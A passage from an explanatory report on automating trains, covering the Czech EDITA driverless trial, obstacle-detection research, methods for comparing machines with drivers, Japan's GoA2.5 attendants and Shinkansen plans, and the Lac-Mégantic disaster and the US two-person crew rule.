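Trains that drive themselves while a driver watches are already in service in Europe. Thameslink trains use ATO over ETCS through central London, and the Hamburg S-Bahn began carrying passengers this way in 2021. These were one-off projects, but the EU specifications of 2023 set a common standard, so that one manufacturer's train can run automatically on track that another equipped. The standard is spreading gradually. High Speed 2, the new line between London and the West Midlands, awarded its contracts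 for ATO over ETCS in January 2025, according to Railway Gazette's *Rail automation news*. Finland's main lines had their first demonstration only in 2026, when a train braking from 100 km/h stopped within 30 to 80 cm of its target (Railway News' *Siemens Mobility Completes GoA2 ETCS Stops with High Accuracy in Finland* (2026)).

Progress without a driver has been much slower. Shift2Rail, the EU research programme that came before Europe's Rail, planned the first GoA4 pilot demonstrations on main lines for 2022. Its projects produced early prototypes, but in 2026 GoA3 and GoA4 on open main lines are still demonstrations. Railvolution's *AutomatedTrain showcases the future of driverless rail travel* (2026) describes a regional train that Siemens Mobility, Deutsche Bahn and their partners presented in September 2026. After receiving a command to start, the train tests its own equipment and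 moves between its parking place and the start of its service with no driver. This is a sensible place to begin because the train has no passengers on board, and trains in sidings usually move slowly enough to stop within a short distance.

The research has also fallen behind schedule. *D46.1* (2025), the Europe's Rail test plan for the Czech pilot line, was due in July 2024 but arrived in June 2025. According to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, the programme cancelled a different demonstration because it could not get a locomotive.

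### A driverless train on a Czech branch line

The European project closest to driverless passenger service on an open line is in the Czech Republic, where the signalling company AŽD owns a 24 km line between Kopidlno and Dolní Bousov. The line has little traffic and several unprotected level crossings. AŽD has rebuilt an old railcar as a test train called EDITA. Gurnik, Matowicki and colleagues explain what the train needs besides ETCS and ordinary ATO in *The Latest Advancements in Fully Automated Train Operation Incorporating EU-RAIL Results*.

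Suppose a car has stalled on one of the crossings. A digital map on the train holds the crossing's location, along with the gradients and speed limits. Using the map requires the train's exact position. ETCS calculates this by measuring how far the wheels have turned and correcting the result at transponders in the track. This may not be accurate enough for driverless running, so a separate unit combines satellite positioning with motion sensors. Cameras, infrared sensors and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, detect the car. The driving module then triggers braking.

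ETCS has no function for handling obstacles, because its designers assumed that a driver would be watching the track. The project therefore put a software layer between ETCS and the automation so that the train can react to obstacles without changes to the ETCS core. This should make approval easier, since railways across Europe already rely on that core.

If the automation fails, a remote driver can take over by radio. The project also plans to test remote driving in normal operation. Remote driving needs a dependable connection with very little delay, and a driver who loses the picture can do little except stop the train. It saves staff only if one person can cover several trains, which requires faults to be rare and not to affect many trains at once. But a radio failure or a storm could affect every train on a line.

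When the team planned its tests, the specification still had gaps in positioning and perception, the parts an open line needs most. The team filled these gaps with interim solutions.

#### What happened with passengers on board

From April to early October 2025, EDITA carried passengers for more than 3,000 km at up to 60 km/h. AŽD reports that the software and controls had no faults and that the train stopped only for real obstacles, including a herd of sheep, a hare, a doe and a car whose driver ignored the stop signal at a crossing.

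A driver stayed on board to monitor the system, work the doors and press the vigilance button, which regulations require. If the driver doesn't press it regularly, the train brakes. On the first passenger journey, the driver forgot the button while explaining the system to reporters, and the train stopped, according to Expats.cz's *Czechia's first driverless passenger train takes to the railways*.

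The results are encouraging, but EDITA covered only 3,000 km. Even if it had no failures over that distance, its true failure rate could still be as high as one per 1,000 km, at the 95% confidence level. By comparison, Rio Tinto's trains covered 4.5 million km without drivers in about a year. The hare also shows why stopping for everything is not a complete answer. An unnecessary stop on a quiet branch line delays the train by a minute or two, but on a busy main line it delays every train behind, and sudden braking can injure standing passengers.

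Gurnik and colleagues planned further tests for early 2026, with more than 20 use cases and equipment from several suppliers. The project closed in June 2026 with a conference in Prague and a visit to the test site, but detailed results from those tests do not appear to be public. In October 2026 AŽD was still testing on its own line, with both the railcar and a light battery vehicle made from a withdrawn tram, according to e15's *Strojvedoucí na regionálních tratích může nahradit technologie*. The company wants to run a daily autonomous service on a second line, between Čížkovice and Obrnice, by 2030.

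### Teaching a train to recognise people

Software that recognises people learns from labelled pictures, and railways have far fewer than car makers. *RailGoerl24* (Tagiew, Wunderlich and colleagues, 2025) found only seven open collections from 2019 to 2023 that were filmed from rail or tram tracks and had people labelled. It adds another, with 12,205 images and 33,556 labels, filmed in a single day at a German test centre. The actors included children, elderly people, somebody in a kangaroo costume and a person lying on the track.

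The team could not safely drive a train towards the actors, so it filmed them from a train that was backing away. As a result, software cannot learn from the sequences what a person looks like as a train approaches. The collection also has no night footage. The actors agreed to appear with their faces unblurred, because software trained on blurred faces might learn to detect the blur and miss a real person.

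Distant objects are also hard to detect, because a small object 400 metres away covers only a handful of pixels. In a quick check for *Milestone Determination for Autonomous Railway Operation*, the York researchers trained a standard detection program on an open German rail dataset and tested it on British pictures of green signals 400 metres away. It detected none of them. The German dataset was meant mainly for nearer objects, and companies also have private data, so the result is weak evidence about the best current systems.

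*Driving-Over Detection in the Railway Environment* tested how a driverless train could detect that it has hit something. Engineers fitted 42 sensors to an empty freight wagon and rolled it over 60 objects, such as bones, roof tiles, wood and steel. A neural network using the vibration sensors distinguished these impacts from ordinary bumps with an average accuracy of 99.6%, compared with 85% and 89% for two simpler methods. However, the wagon moved at only 5 to 15 km/h, and a passenger train at full speed produces much more vibration of its own.

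### Three ways to get a risk accepted

No detection system will catch every obstacle, so an authority has to decide how many misses it can accept. On European main lines the answer comes from an EU regulation of 2013 on assessing risk. It covers what is acceptable before a train enters service and leaves aside who is liable after an accident. A company can justify a risk in one or more of three ways:

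- It can follow codes of practice, meaning established rules for that kind of equipment.
- It can compare the new system with a reference system, which is a similar system that has already proved acceptably safe in use.
- It can estimate the risk explicitly, from how often something will go wrong and how bad the consequences will be.

Railways usually assure safety by following codes of practice. Two of the British professionals whom Hunter and colleagues interviewed had helped open new lines, and they described following guidelines from earlier lines. The industry updates these guidelines after an incident. But there is no earlier driverless passenger service on an open main line to take guidelines from. The York researchers note that European rail standards also give no concrete way to approve software that has learned from examples.

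An explicit estimate needs to start from how often obstacles appear on the track. Railways record obstacles that trains hit, but rarely those that moved away or that a driver avoided.

The remaining option is comparison with a reference system, and the obvious one is the driver. *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains* (Tagiew and Balaji, 2025) sets out how this could work under the regulation. Tagiew and Balaji work at a research centre of the German rail authority but do not speak for it. A reference system must have similar functions and interfaces to the new one and be used in similar operating and environmental conditions. Because the two need only be similar, a company does not have to copy the driver's whole mind. It can list the driver's separate functions, such as detecting an object and deciding whether it is an obstacle, and compare performance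 on each.

Specialists agree that an ordinary colour camera is similar to a human eye, so a camera system needs only a fairly simple comparison with the driver. A system that relies on lidar is less similar. Its maker must find another reference system or use one of the other two routes to approval, and still show at least the same level of safety. But lidar provides its own light and can work in the dark, when drivers see worst, so the design that is legally easier to approve may not be the safer one.

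### How well drivers detect obstacles

Comparing a machine with a driver requires measurements of drivers, and few exist. Tagiew and Balaji collect results from several countries. The table below gives some of them, with a rough calculation of the highest speed from which a train could stop within each distance listed. The calculation allows two seconds to react, then assumes the train slows by 1 metre per second every second.

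| Object | Typical distance at which drivers saw it | Highest speed from which the train could stop |
|---|---|---|
| Person in a safety jacket | 400 m | 95 km/h |
| Car | 300 m | 81 km/h |
| Person | 240 m | 72 km/h |
| Car or person at night | under 60 m | under 33 km/h |
| Fallen tree | 60 m | 33 km/h |
| Fallen rock | 30 m | 22 km/h |

The figures for cars and people come from German field experiments. Those for trees and rocks come from Japanese accident records, which probably leave out many cases where the driver saw the obstacle early and stopped. Even so, the distances explain why a driver who keeps a good lookout often can't prevent a collision. The same train would need about 440 metres to stop from 100 km/h and more than a kilometre from 160 km/h.

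#### 711 measurements in two simulators

To add better data, Tagiew and Balaji published 711 measurements from experiments with 43 qualified train drivers. A team at the Technical University of Berlin tested 18 of them in one simulator, and the German Aerospace Center tested the remaining 25 in another. Orange or brown cubes, 90 or 180 cm high, appeared about 800 metres ahead of the train. The drivers had to sound the horn as soon as they saw one, and the researchers recorded their reaction time and distance from the cube. The researchers varied the train's speed (40, 100 or 160 km/h), the colour contrast and the type of train protection.

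The drivers knew that cubes would appear, and on many runs they saw eight in about half an hour. A real driver may go for weeks without meeting an obstacle. The vigilance experiments that Bainbridge cites suggest that people react worse when events are that rare, so the drivers probably did better in the simulator than they would on a real line. They also knew that they would not hit the cubes and did not have to brake. All the cubes stood on or beside straight track, where nothing hid them.

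The largest gap is that the cleaned data do not show how many cubes the drivers missed. For safety, failing to see an obstacle matters more than seeing it half a second late. Tagiew and Balaji say the raw data might provide the number. They offer the measurements for regulators and engineers to analyse and do not propose a pass mark.

#### Estimating the collisions that drivers prevent

*Analysing Railway Accidents* (Lahneche, Haag and colleagues, 2024) uses a large European operator's list of 921 collisions and similar incidents in one region since January 2022, of which 611 had a usable location. The list doesn't show how often drivers stopped in time, because nobody recorded those cases.

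To work around this, they assumed that at night and on curves a driver never sees an obstacle early enough to stop, so every obstacle leads to a collision. The collision rate in those conditions then equals the rate at which obstacles appear. If obstacles are equally common in daylight on straight track, any lower collision rate there must be due to drivers stopping in time.

Trains did 41.55% of their running in daylight on straight track, but only 33.72% of the accidents happened there. The other 58.45% of running had 66.28% of the accidents. The share of collisions that drivers avoid in good visibility is therefore

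1 − (33.72 ÷ 41.55) ÷ (66.28 ÷ 58.45) = 28%.

Good visibility covers only 41.55% of running, so drivers avoid about 12% of collisions overall. Because the sample is small, the share they avoid in good visibility could be from 16% to 40%.

That range does not include the uncertainty in the assumptions, which could shift the answer in either direction. Lahneche and colleagues counted track as curved if its radius was below 10 km. A driver can often see several hundred metres round such a gentle bend, and slow trains can stop for some obstacles even at night. If drivers do avoid some collisions in conditions where the method assumes they can't, obstacles are more common than it assumes and drivers are better than it suggests. On the other hand, wild animals were one of the three most common causes of accidents. If more of them cross the track at night, the method would overestimate how much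 drivers reduce collisions by day.

The study's figures give the method some support. If darkness and curves both made stopping impossible, the accident rate on curves by day should match the rate on straight track at night. The two rates differ by only about 8%.

The study also counts every collision as a failure, regardless of the train's speed at impact. A driver who brakes too late to stop can still slow the train enough to save lives or prevent a derailment.

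### Equal to the driver, better, or judged with the whole railway?

Lahneche and colleagues conclude that a driverless train should detect obstacles at least as well as a driver, and that nobody should expect it to avoid every collision. Four of the six authors work for Futurail, a company that develops driverless train technology and would benefit from a modest standard. But their reasoning is sound, within limits. If drivers prevent 12% of collisions, a train with no lookout would have only about 13% more. Keeping every driver, or buying very expensive sensors, would be hard to justify by that number alone.

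An average like this counts all obstacles equally, although a hare on the track is much less dangerous than a lorry. In *Analysis of the Safety Level of Obstacle Detection in Autonomous Railway Vehicles*, Rosić, Stamenkovic and colleagues consider obstacles by category. They surveyed Serbian train drivers on how they react to each kind and used the answers, with accident statistics, to propose safety criteria. This is a better basis for approval, because a detector could match a driver's overall record by doing very well with cars and badly with children, and no regulator should accept that.

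Machines are also more likely than drivers to share a fault. One tired driver misses something that the next driver sees, but if a software update stops a detector from recognising people in dark coats, every train with that update has the same fault. A fleet could therefore match drivers on average and still have a much greater risk of several similar accidents before anybody finds the cause.

These are reasons to require automated trains to be safer than drivers, not just as safe, as RATP did on Paris's Line 1. Platform doors kept most people off the track there, so RATP could promise this without needing to recognise a person from half a kilometre away. On an open line, the same requirement could delay automation for many years. The requirement would be reasonable if drivers already prevented most accidents, but the available estimate suggests that they prevent rather few.

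The professionals whom Hunter and colleagues interviewed would judge safety differently again, by looking at the whole railway. They pointed to the 2020 derailment near Stonehaven in Scotland, where a train hit debris washed onto the track. It seems unlikely that anyone in the cab could have seen the debris in time. The railway had known about problems with the earthworks there, and the drain meant to deal with them was substandard, so a better drain would have helped more than a better lookout.

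The same applies to level crossings, where AŽD is testing cameras that detect cars and pedestrians and signal to the train whether the way is clear. These cameras can warn a train that is several kilometres away, round a curve and in the dark, when no driver or sensor in the cab could see the crossing. Rio Tinto also put its detectors at the crossings.

Judging the safety of the whole railway therefore directs money to where it prevents the most accidents, but it also creates a loophole. A company could add crossing cameras, remove the driver and truthfully report that the line had become safer, even though keeping the driver as well might have made it safer still. London had the same argument about platform doors. A regulator can close the loophole by asking how much each change contributes separately, and whether the railway could reasonably afford both the cameras and a driver.

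#### Support for automation

British passenger drivers wrongly pass only about one stop signal in 43,000, according to research that Hunter and colleagues cite. Their interviewees thought that training had reached the limit of what people can do, and the research suggests that only technology such as ETCS can improve the figure. The interviewees preferred equipment that helps drivers over equipment that replaces them. A new driver typically takes 13 to 18 months to master a first route. A digital map can store the route's signals and speed limits, but not necessarily a driver's knowledge of where people tend to take a short cut across the line.

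More widely, Europe's Rail reports that support depends on reliability, human oversight and clear information about cybersecurity, and that it varies by region.

### Many owners and mixed fleets

Even with an approved detector, a European railway would have to pay to fit it to trains that differ in age, design and ownership. Shift2Rail counted more than 20 national train protection systems that it hoped ETCS would replace. A locomotive that crosses borders may have to work with several. Until every line on its route is ready for driverless running, it needs a driver for at least part of the journey, and the operator saves little by removing the driver from the rest.

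The costs and benefits are also split between different companies. One organisation usually owns the track and would pay for the crossing cameras, radio network and digital maps. Others own the trains and would pay for the sensors, but would also save on drivers' wages. None of them gains much by moving first. Rio Tinto avoided this problem because it owned both the track and the trains, so the benefits went to the same company that paid the costs.

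The Czech project tries to reduce the cost by making parts interchangeable. AŽD and Wabtec each supply a perception system, AŽD and Alstom each supply a digital map, and the driving module should be able to use any of them without modification. If that works, an operator will not have to depend on one manufacturer for decades, and suppliers can spread their development costs over many fleets. But each new combination needs checking. In the Yokohama accident, two components with good records became dangerous when engineers combined them.

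As on the metros, many of the promised benefits do not require removing the driver. Shift2Rail advertised energy savings of up to 45% and, together with new signalling and communications, up to 50% more capacity. A train can save energy by driving itself more smoothly at GoA2, and much of the extra capacity comes from running trains closer together. The additional gain from GoA3 or GoA4 is mainly in staffing.

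That gain should be greatest on quiet regional lines, where one driver may carry only a few dozen passengers. AŽD says it aims to make such lines cheaper to run and to ease the shortage of drivers. But these lines also have unprotected crossings, unfenced track and the least income to pay for improvements. AŽD has already invested more than 200 million Czech crowns, about €8 million, in the project. Later trains should cost much less than a prototype, but poor rural lines could afford them only if they were cheap.

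AŽD also controls the track at its present test site and on the line it hopes to automate by 2030, built the test train, and makes the signalling. Its position is much like Rio Tinto's, on a very small scale. Most of Europe's regional lines have no owner like that.

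## Japan: attendants without driving licences and plans for driverless bullet trains

Japan's regional railways, like Europe's, have many level crossings, long stretches of unfenced track and little money. In response, JR Kyushu, the main railway company on the island of Kyushu, has run self-driving trains on its Kashii Line, in and around the city of Fukuoka, since March 2024. An attendant without a driving licence sits at the front to watch the track, stop the train in an emergency and lead passengers to safety if they have to get off.

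Japan's Ministry of Land, Infrastructure, Transport and Tourism (MLIT) calls this GoA2.5 because it falls between GoA2, which has a driver, and GoA3, which has an attendant who does not have to sit at the front.

### How the ministry divided up the driver's job

In December 2018 MLIT set up an expert committee to work out how ordinary lines could run without drivers. Until then, Japan had allowed this only on lines designed for it, with platform doors and no level crossings. The committee's interim report, MLIT's *鉄道における自動運転技術検討会 令和元年度とりまとめ* (2020), gives two reasons for adding GoA2.5: drivers were becoming hard to find, and the sensors that might watch the track in their place still needed testing. Thirteen of the committee's 22 members came from railway companies, including JR Kyushu, and none came from a union.

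The final report, MLIT's *鉄道における自動運転技術検討会 とりまとめ* (2022), requires an automated line to be at least as safe as it was with drivers. A new line must be as safe as an existing line that is similarly separated from its surroundings.

The committee doubted that measurements of drivers, like those of Tagiew and Balaji, could set a standard for obstacle detection, partly for a legal reason. Japanese railway law does not oblige drivers to find obstacles on the track, so there is no official level of performance for a camera to match. Because trains need several hundred metres to stop and drivers also have to check their instruments and timetable, the law forbids people to enter the track and makes the railway's maintenance staff responsible for keeping it clear. The committee describes a driver who brakes for an obstacle as acting in self-defence, and cites the Civil Code.

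This argument helps railway companies because it makes the driver's lookout seem legally unnecessary. But the committee accepts that drivers prevent some accidents, so a company that removed the lookout without replacing it would fail the equal-safety rule. The table below condenses the committee's division of the driver's work in its summary, MLIT's *鉄道における自動運転技術検討会のとりまとめ（概要）* (2022).

| Driver's task | GoA2.5 | GoA3 |
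|---|---|---|
| Controlling speed | Equipment | Equipment |
| Doors and departure | Equipment or attendant | Equipment or attendant |
| Keeping the track ahead safe | Attendant | A combination of fences, crossing detectors and sensors |
| Emergencies and evacuation | Equipment, attendant or controllers | Equipment, attendant, station staff or controllers |
| Moving again after an emergency stop | Equipment, on controllers' instructions | Equipment, on controllers' instructions |

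### What the attendant may do

The committee limits attendants to tasks in which a mistake cannot cause a collision between trains. They can press a button to confirm that the doors are shut and the train may leave, because the protection system would stop the train if they were wrong. They cannot drive, because either the system locks the manual controls or they have no key for them.

If a car is on a crossing ahead, the attendant sounds the horn and presses the emergency stop button. If the train does not slow down, the attendant applies a backup brake. These tasks take the same eyesight and physical fitness as driving, so the committee generally expects attendants to meet the same medical standard as drivers. Except in tunnels and on viaducts, the train must also have a device that stops it if the attendant collapses.

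After the stop, the attendant reports to a controller and follows instructions. If the train has stopped on a bridge where passengers could not easily get off, the controller can have the attendant press a button that makes ATO move the train somewhere better, but must first make sure that it has not derailed. If the automatic system has failed, the company sends a licensed driver or leads the passengers off. Attendants may order an evacuation themselves only if it is urgent and they cannot reach a controller.

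This design avoids one problem that Bainbridge described. Attendants never take over the driving, so they have no driving skills to lose and do not have to judge speed and braking distance in a few seconds. But they still have to stay alert while little happens.

Attendants also have fewer choices than a driver. A driver who sees somebody standing near the track can slow down, sound the horn and watch what the person does. An attendant can sound the horn, but can slow the train only by making an emergency stop. That delays the service, and the attendant then needs a controller's permission to move again. MLIT is concerned that attendants may hesitate to make an emergency stop and wants thorough training to prevent this. It also recommends keeping people off the track more effectively, so that attendants face fewer doubtful cases.

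A second button that made ATO continue slowly might help more than training. The committee does not allow attendants to run the train at reduced speed as a precaution, presumably because deciding when to do so requires a driver's judgement. But pressing the button unnecessarily would delay the train only slightly, and ATO would still control the speed.

### The Kashii Line

The Kashii Line is about 25 km long and has 16 stations and 46 level crossings, according to the local news site Fukuoka Now. It has one crossing about every 540 metres, compared with one every 16 km on Rio Tinto's railway. Equipping every crossing with detectors would have been expensive for a local railway.

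#### Automatic driving on an older protection system

Japan's technical rules had allowed automatic driving only on lines with ATC, a form of train protection whose usual version sends information to trains continuously. Many conventional lines instead have ATS, which sends information only at certain points, through transponders in the track. In JR Kyushu's version, ATS-DK, equipment on the train receives the distance to the next stopping point from a transponder, calculates a braking curve and keeps checking the train's speed against it.

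In September 2019, JR Kyushu presented the ministry's committee with its plan to drive trains automatically using ATS-DK. *Analysis of Railway Innovation from the Perspective of Institutional Logic* (Ando, 2025) describes how the company used this older system to balance safety and cost while promoting a change in the rules.

Using ATS in this way creates three technical problems, and the committee proposed an answer to each:

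- A signal may turn red after a train has passed the transponder. A special signal or an alarm can alert the attendant, who then presses the stop button.
- A train leaving a station may not receive any information until it reaches the first transponder. Until then, ATO follows a fixed speed curve that would stop the train before the signal.
- ATS may not supervise speeds below about 10 km/h, so ATO must bring the train to a complete stop reliably.

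ATO therefore performs some of the protection system's functions, unlike on European main lines. ATS still backs it up, but ATO needs some fail-safe functions of its own and has to stop the train accurately. MLIT's *日本鉄道賞表彰選考委員会による特別賞*, the citation for an award to JR Kyushu, praises the company for avoiding major investment along the track. As a result, safety depends more on the software on the train.

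#### Trials and service

The first trials ran from February 2019 to February 2020 and the second from December 2020 to March 2024, according to the Japan Transport and Tourism Research Institute (JTTRI). Fukuoka Now's *JR Kyushu Conducts First Driverless Train on JR Rails* reports that at the start of the second period, a two-car train carried passengers on twelve return trips a day over part of the line. In 2022 the train still had a licensed driver at the front, who pressed the button to start it and then kept a hand ready on the emergency stop.

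The committee recommended trials with a driver on board. As at Rio Tinto, however, these trials tested the equipment better than the work staff would do afterwards. A driver already knows the route and is used to deciding when to brake, so such a trial may not show whether someone with less training would hesitate.

The award citation mentions no accidents since the line began commercial GoA2.5 service. It also gives no figures for how often attendants stop trains, how many of those stops are necessary or how long passengers wait for a driver after a failure. Those figures would be more useful than a record without accidents, because less than three years on a 25 km line is too little service to measure the risk of rare accidents.

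JR Kyushu plans to extend the system to parts of two busier routes, the Kagoshima and Nippo main lines, by late 2027. Fukuoka Now's *JR Kyushu to Expand Driverless Train Operations* reports an investment of about ¥3 billion, or very roughly €20 million. This is far less than it cost to automate Line 1 in Paris, but JR Kyushu will still need somebody in every cab. Licensed drivers will first supervise the automatic trains between Mojiko and Kokura and between Kokura and Usa.

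Other companies are interested but have made less progress. Nankai, a private railway near Osaka, began GoA2.5 trials on its Wakayamako Line in August 2023. In June 2025, JTTRI still listed no date for commercial service there.

### Could the attendant leave the cab?

JTTRI's chairman said in 2025 that Japan's railways were far behind other countries in automation and that the final goal was GoA4, with GoA2.5 and GoA3 as steps towards it (JTTRI). On a line with crossings, moving from GoA2.5 to GoA3 is much harder than reaching GoA2.5, because the railway must find another way to do the attendant's job of watching the track ahead.

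The ministry's committee sketched two ways to do this. The first, for a line where trains run at up to about 120 km/h, would need fences, platform gates, barriers beside nearby roads and obstacle detectors at crossings. Cameras or sensors on the train would have to detect something the size of a car about 100 metres ahead. A train at full speed needs several times that distance to stop, so the cameras or sensors could only reduce the force of a collision. The fences and crossing detectors would have to prevent most accidents.

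The other way is to run slowly. At 40 km/h a train can stop in about 84 metres, on the same assumptions as the earlier table of drivers' sighting distances, so the same sensors could prevent the collision. The railway could then do without fences and keep simple crossings, and the committee suggests having only one train on the line at a time to cut costs further. That might suit a very quiet branch line. On a busier one, passengers would lose a lot of time so that the railway could save one attendant's wages.

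### Bullet trains

Unlike the Kashii Line, Japan's high-speed lines, the Shinkansen, run on their own track without level crossings, which removes most of the need for a lookout. For fully separated lines, the committee's example includes equipment to detect an impact and a maintenance worker who rides at the front of the first train each day, but no cameras on the train to detect obstacles.

JR East (2024) plans to use this advantage on the Joetsu Shinkansen, which links Tokyo with Niigata on the north-west coast. It will start at the Niigata end:

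- In fiscal 2028, which ends in March 2029, trains will run at GoA2 over the 60.8 km between Nagaoka and the Niigata depot.
- From fiscal 2029, empty trains will run at GoA4 on the 5.1 km between Niigata station and the depot.
- By the mid-2030s, JR East plans to extend GoA2 to Tokyo, followed by GoA3 for passenger trains along the whole route.

JR East calls the Joetsu Shinkansen the first high-speed line in the world chosen for driverless running. Starting with empty trains makes sense because there are no passengers to evacuate. It also makes sense to start farther from Tokyo, since trains nearer the city share track with other Shinkansen services, which probably makes changes there more complicated.

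Drivers on these trains also feel when something is wrong with the ride. JR East is developing a function that uses existing monitoring equipment on the wheel assemblies to detect abnormal vibration and stop the train. The company will introduce the function with the empty trains in fiscal 2029, so it will have several years to find out how often the function stops a train unnecessarily before passengers depend on it.

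JR Central, which runs the Tokaido Shinkansen between Tokyo and Osaka, has announced a more cautious change. From July 2029 its new trains will control their own speed and stop automatically, but drivers will start them and brake in emergencies, according to Tuoi Tre News' *JR Tokai to introduce 1st autonomous shinkansen train* (2026). This is GoA2, although the headline calls it autonomous. The time between detecting an earthquake and braking will also fall to about a tenth of what it is now.

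JR East's plan could save more staff per train than JR Kyushu's. Shinkansen trains carry conductors as well as a driver, so at GoA3 JR East could remove the driver and still have someone on board to help passengers. On the Kashii Line, one attendant replaces one driver, so JR Kyushu needs as many people as before, although it can choose from more recruits and train them more cheaply.

### When there are too few drivers

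The Japan Times (2023) reported that Japanese railway companies had avoided automating existing lines because of the safety risks, but changed course as the falling population reduced the supply of drivers. JR Kyushu said it launched its driverless trains because it expected difficulty recruiting drivers and wanted to spend less on training, according to Fukuoka Now's *JR Kyushu Launches Driverless Trains on Kashii Line*.

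Smaller railways already struggle to cover their timetables. In a survey of 172 operators, 122 said they replaced drivers who left suddenly with licence holders from other departments, according to MLIT's *地域鉄道における運転士確保に向けた緊急連絡会議における意見交換内容（概要）*, the summary of an emergency meeting on the problem. In July 2024 the government lowered the minimum age for taking the driver's examination from 20 to 18. By December one teenager had passed, according to the summary of the next meeting, MLIT's *第２回地域鉄道における運転士確保に向けた緊急連絡会議における意見交換内容（概要）*. The government also opened railway jobs to more foreign workers and was arranging to recruit people leaving the armed forces.

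A shortage of drivers makes automation easier to negotiate. RATP had to find other jobs for many of its Line 1 drivers, but a company that cannot fill its vacancies can automate as drivers retire. If the alternative is fewer trains, the remaining drivers and the passengers both have a reason to accept automation.

However, a shortage of drivers also depends on pay. Only 18 of the 172 operators reported improving pay or working conditions, and seven of those had raised basic wages. The survey collected examples, so it may have missed some pay rises. Many rural railways could not afford to raise pay. Still, a union could reasonably ask whether a company needs unlicensed attendants because too few people want to drive trains or because it pays drivers too little. It could also ask for higher pay for attendants, who are responsible for watching the track, as drivers are, but lack a driver's status.

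Railways using GoA2.5 also still need licensed drivers, because one has to reach the train when the automatic system fails. The committee warned that service could take longer to recover than with a driver on board. Rio Tinto also needs drivers for this, but a small Japanese railway that stops training them would have far fewer to call on.

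## American freight railways and the two-person crew rule

Japan let unlicensed attendants replace drivers partly because drivers were becoming hard to find. In the United States, by contrast, a federal rule has required most freight trains to carry at least two people since June 2024, although the largest railways would like to run them with one. The dispute that led to the rule began with an accident in Canada.

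### The runaway at Lac-Mégantic

At about 10:50 pm on 5 July 2013, a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil in 72 tank cars stopped for the night at Nantes, Quebec, according to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Lac-Mégantic runaway train and derailment investigation summary*. Its only crew member was the engineer (driver). Following the railway's usual practice, he parked on the main line, at the top of a slope leading down to the town of Lac-Mégantic. He then went to a hotel.

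Two kinds of brake held the train. Hand brakes, which a worker tightens on each vehicle, stay on without power. The locomotives' air brakes hold only while a compressor keeps up the pressure. The engineer set seven hand brakes and left one locomotive running to supply air. He then tested the hand brakes with the air brakes still on, so he could not tell whether the hand brakes alone would hold the train. Investigators later calculated that at least 17 hand brakes would have been needed to hold it without the air brakes.

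The running locomotive caught fire after he left. Firefighters put it out and switched off the engine, following railway policy, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Final Report Lists Many Contributing Factors in Lac-Megantic Derailment* (2014). A railway track foreman came to the scene but did not know how locomotive brakes worked. Over the next hour or so the air leaked away. Shortly before 1 am the train began to roll, and it was travelling at 65 mph when it derailed in the middle of the town. The explosions and fire killed 47 people and destroyed 40 buildings.

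Standing still was therefore not a safe state for this train, because an engine had to keep running to hold it in place. The board's *Investigation findings in the July 2013 rail accident in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec* (2014) lists 18 causes and contributing factors. One is that a safety device on the lead locomotive could have braked the whole train when the firefighters cut the power, but the railway had not wired it to do so.

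#### Would a second crew member have helped?

The board could not conclude that the one-person crew had contributed to the accident. A second person might have noticed that the brake test was wrong, or helped to set another ten hand brakes at the end of a long shift. But both would then have gone to the hotel, so there would still have been nobody on board when the fire started. Wendy Tadros, who chaired the board, said the causes went "far beyond the actions of any single person" (UPI, 2014).

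The board did treat one-person trains as a risk. In a finding reprinted in Elizabeth May's *Transport Canada's final report on Lac-Megantic*, it warned that such trains may run without all the necessary safeguards if the government has no rules for them and does not have to approve the railway's plans. Within weeks of the accident, Canada required at least two people on trains carrying tank cars of dangerous goods.

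In 2018 a jury acquitted the engineer, a traffic controller and a manager of criminal negligence causing death. The railway had only about C$25 million of liability insurance and had gone bankrupt. Most of the compensation, roughly C$450 million, came from about 25 other companies connected with the oil, the tank cars or the railway, which paid in return for protection from lawsuits. Canadian Pacific, which had carried the oil for part of its journey, refused to contribute, and in 2022 a Quebec court found it not liable.

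### Eleven years to a federal rule

American train crews shrank from about five people in the 1960s to two in the 1990s, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit in *Florida East Coast Railway LLC versus Federal Railroad Administration* (2026). The two who remain are the engineer, who drives, and the conductor, who is in charge of the train and its cars, talks to dispatchers and deals with breakdowns. No federal rule set a minimum crew size, but Vantuono (2024) notes in *FRA Crew Size Rule* that union contracts kept the largest railways, known as Class I, from running any one-person trains.

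A month after Lac-Mégantic, the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), the national safety regulator, asked an advisory committee to study crew size. The committee's working group could not agree on recommendations. In 2016 the FRA proposed a two-person minimum with exceptions. In 2019, during Donald Trump's first presidency, it withdrew the proposal and declared that states could not set minimum crews either. A federal appeals court struck down the withdrawal in 2021. According to FreightWaves' *US Circuit Court rejects FRA's actions on train crew size*, the court objected that the agency had gone from proposing a minimum of two people to imposing a maximum of one, without following its usual procedures or fully explaining the change.

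The FRA tried again under President Biden and received about 13,500 comments, more than 98.5% of them in favour. That figure probably reflects how well the unions organised their members more than the safety evidence. The agency issued the final rule, *Train Crew Size Safety Requirements* (2024), in April 2024. The Association of American Railroads (AAR), which represents the big freight companies, called it "unfounded and unnecessary" (Lassen, 2024, *FRA issues rule requiring two-person train crews*). Six railways and two trade associations, including the AAR, challenged the rule in court.

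When Trump returned to office in 2025, the railways had some reason to expect the government to abandon the rule. The FRA now had to remove ten regulations for every new one, according to Progressive Railroading's *Deregulation, streamlining NEPA, grant reform among FRA's priorities, deputy administrator says* (2025). But the administration defended the rule, and on 11 August 2026 the court upheld it by two votes to one, so it remained in effect. The Brotherhood of Locomotive Engineers and Trainmen, the engineers' union, thanked the administration for its "commitment to two-person crews".

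#### Congress and the states

A later administration could still repeal the regulation, and Congress has not written a minimum crew size into law. A railway safety bill introduced in 2023 would have done so but did not pass. In July 2026, Shelley Moore Capito, chair of the Senate's environment and public works committee, was leaning against attaching a disputed rail safety measure to an extension of transport funding (Ogozalek and Marquette, 2026, *Capito throws cold water on adding rail safety language*).

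Several states, including California, Minnesota and Ohio, have their own two-person crew laws. In 2026 Maryland added a narrower one covering freight trains that share a corridor with high-speed or commuter trains, according to Amendment's *HB862 Maryland*. The FRA expects its rule to override state laws on crew size, so these laws may matter mainly if the federal rule disappears. The railways would then probably ask the FRA to block them, as the agency tried to do in 2019.

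### Who may still run a train with one person

The two-person crew rule does not apply to trains under remote control, certain tourist and passenger trains, or some loading and unloading work. For other freight trains, its conditions depend on the cargo and the size of the railway.

| Operation | What the railway must do to use one person |
|---|---|
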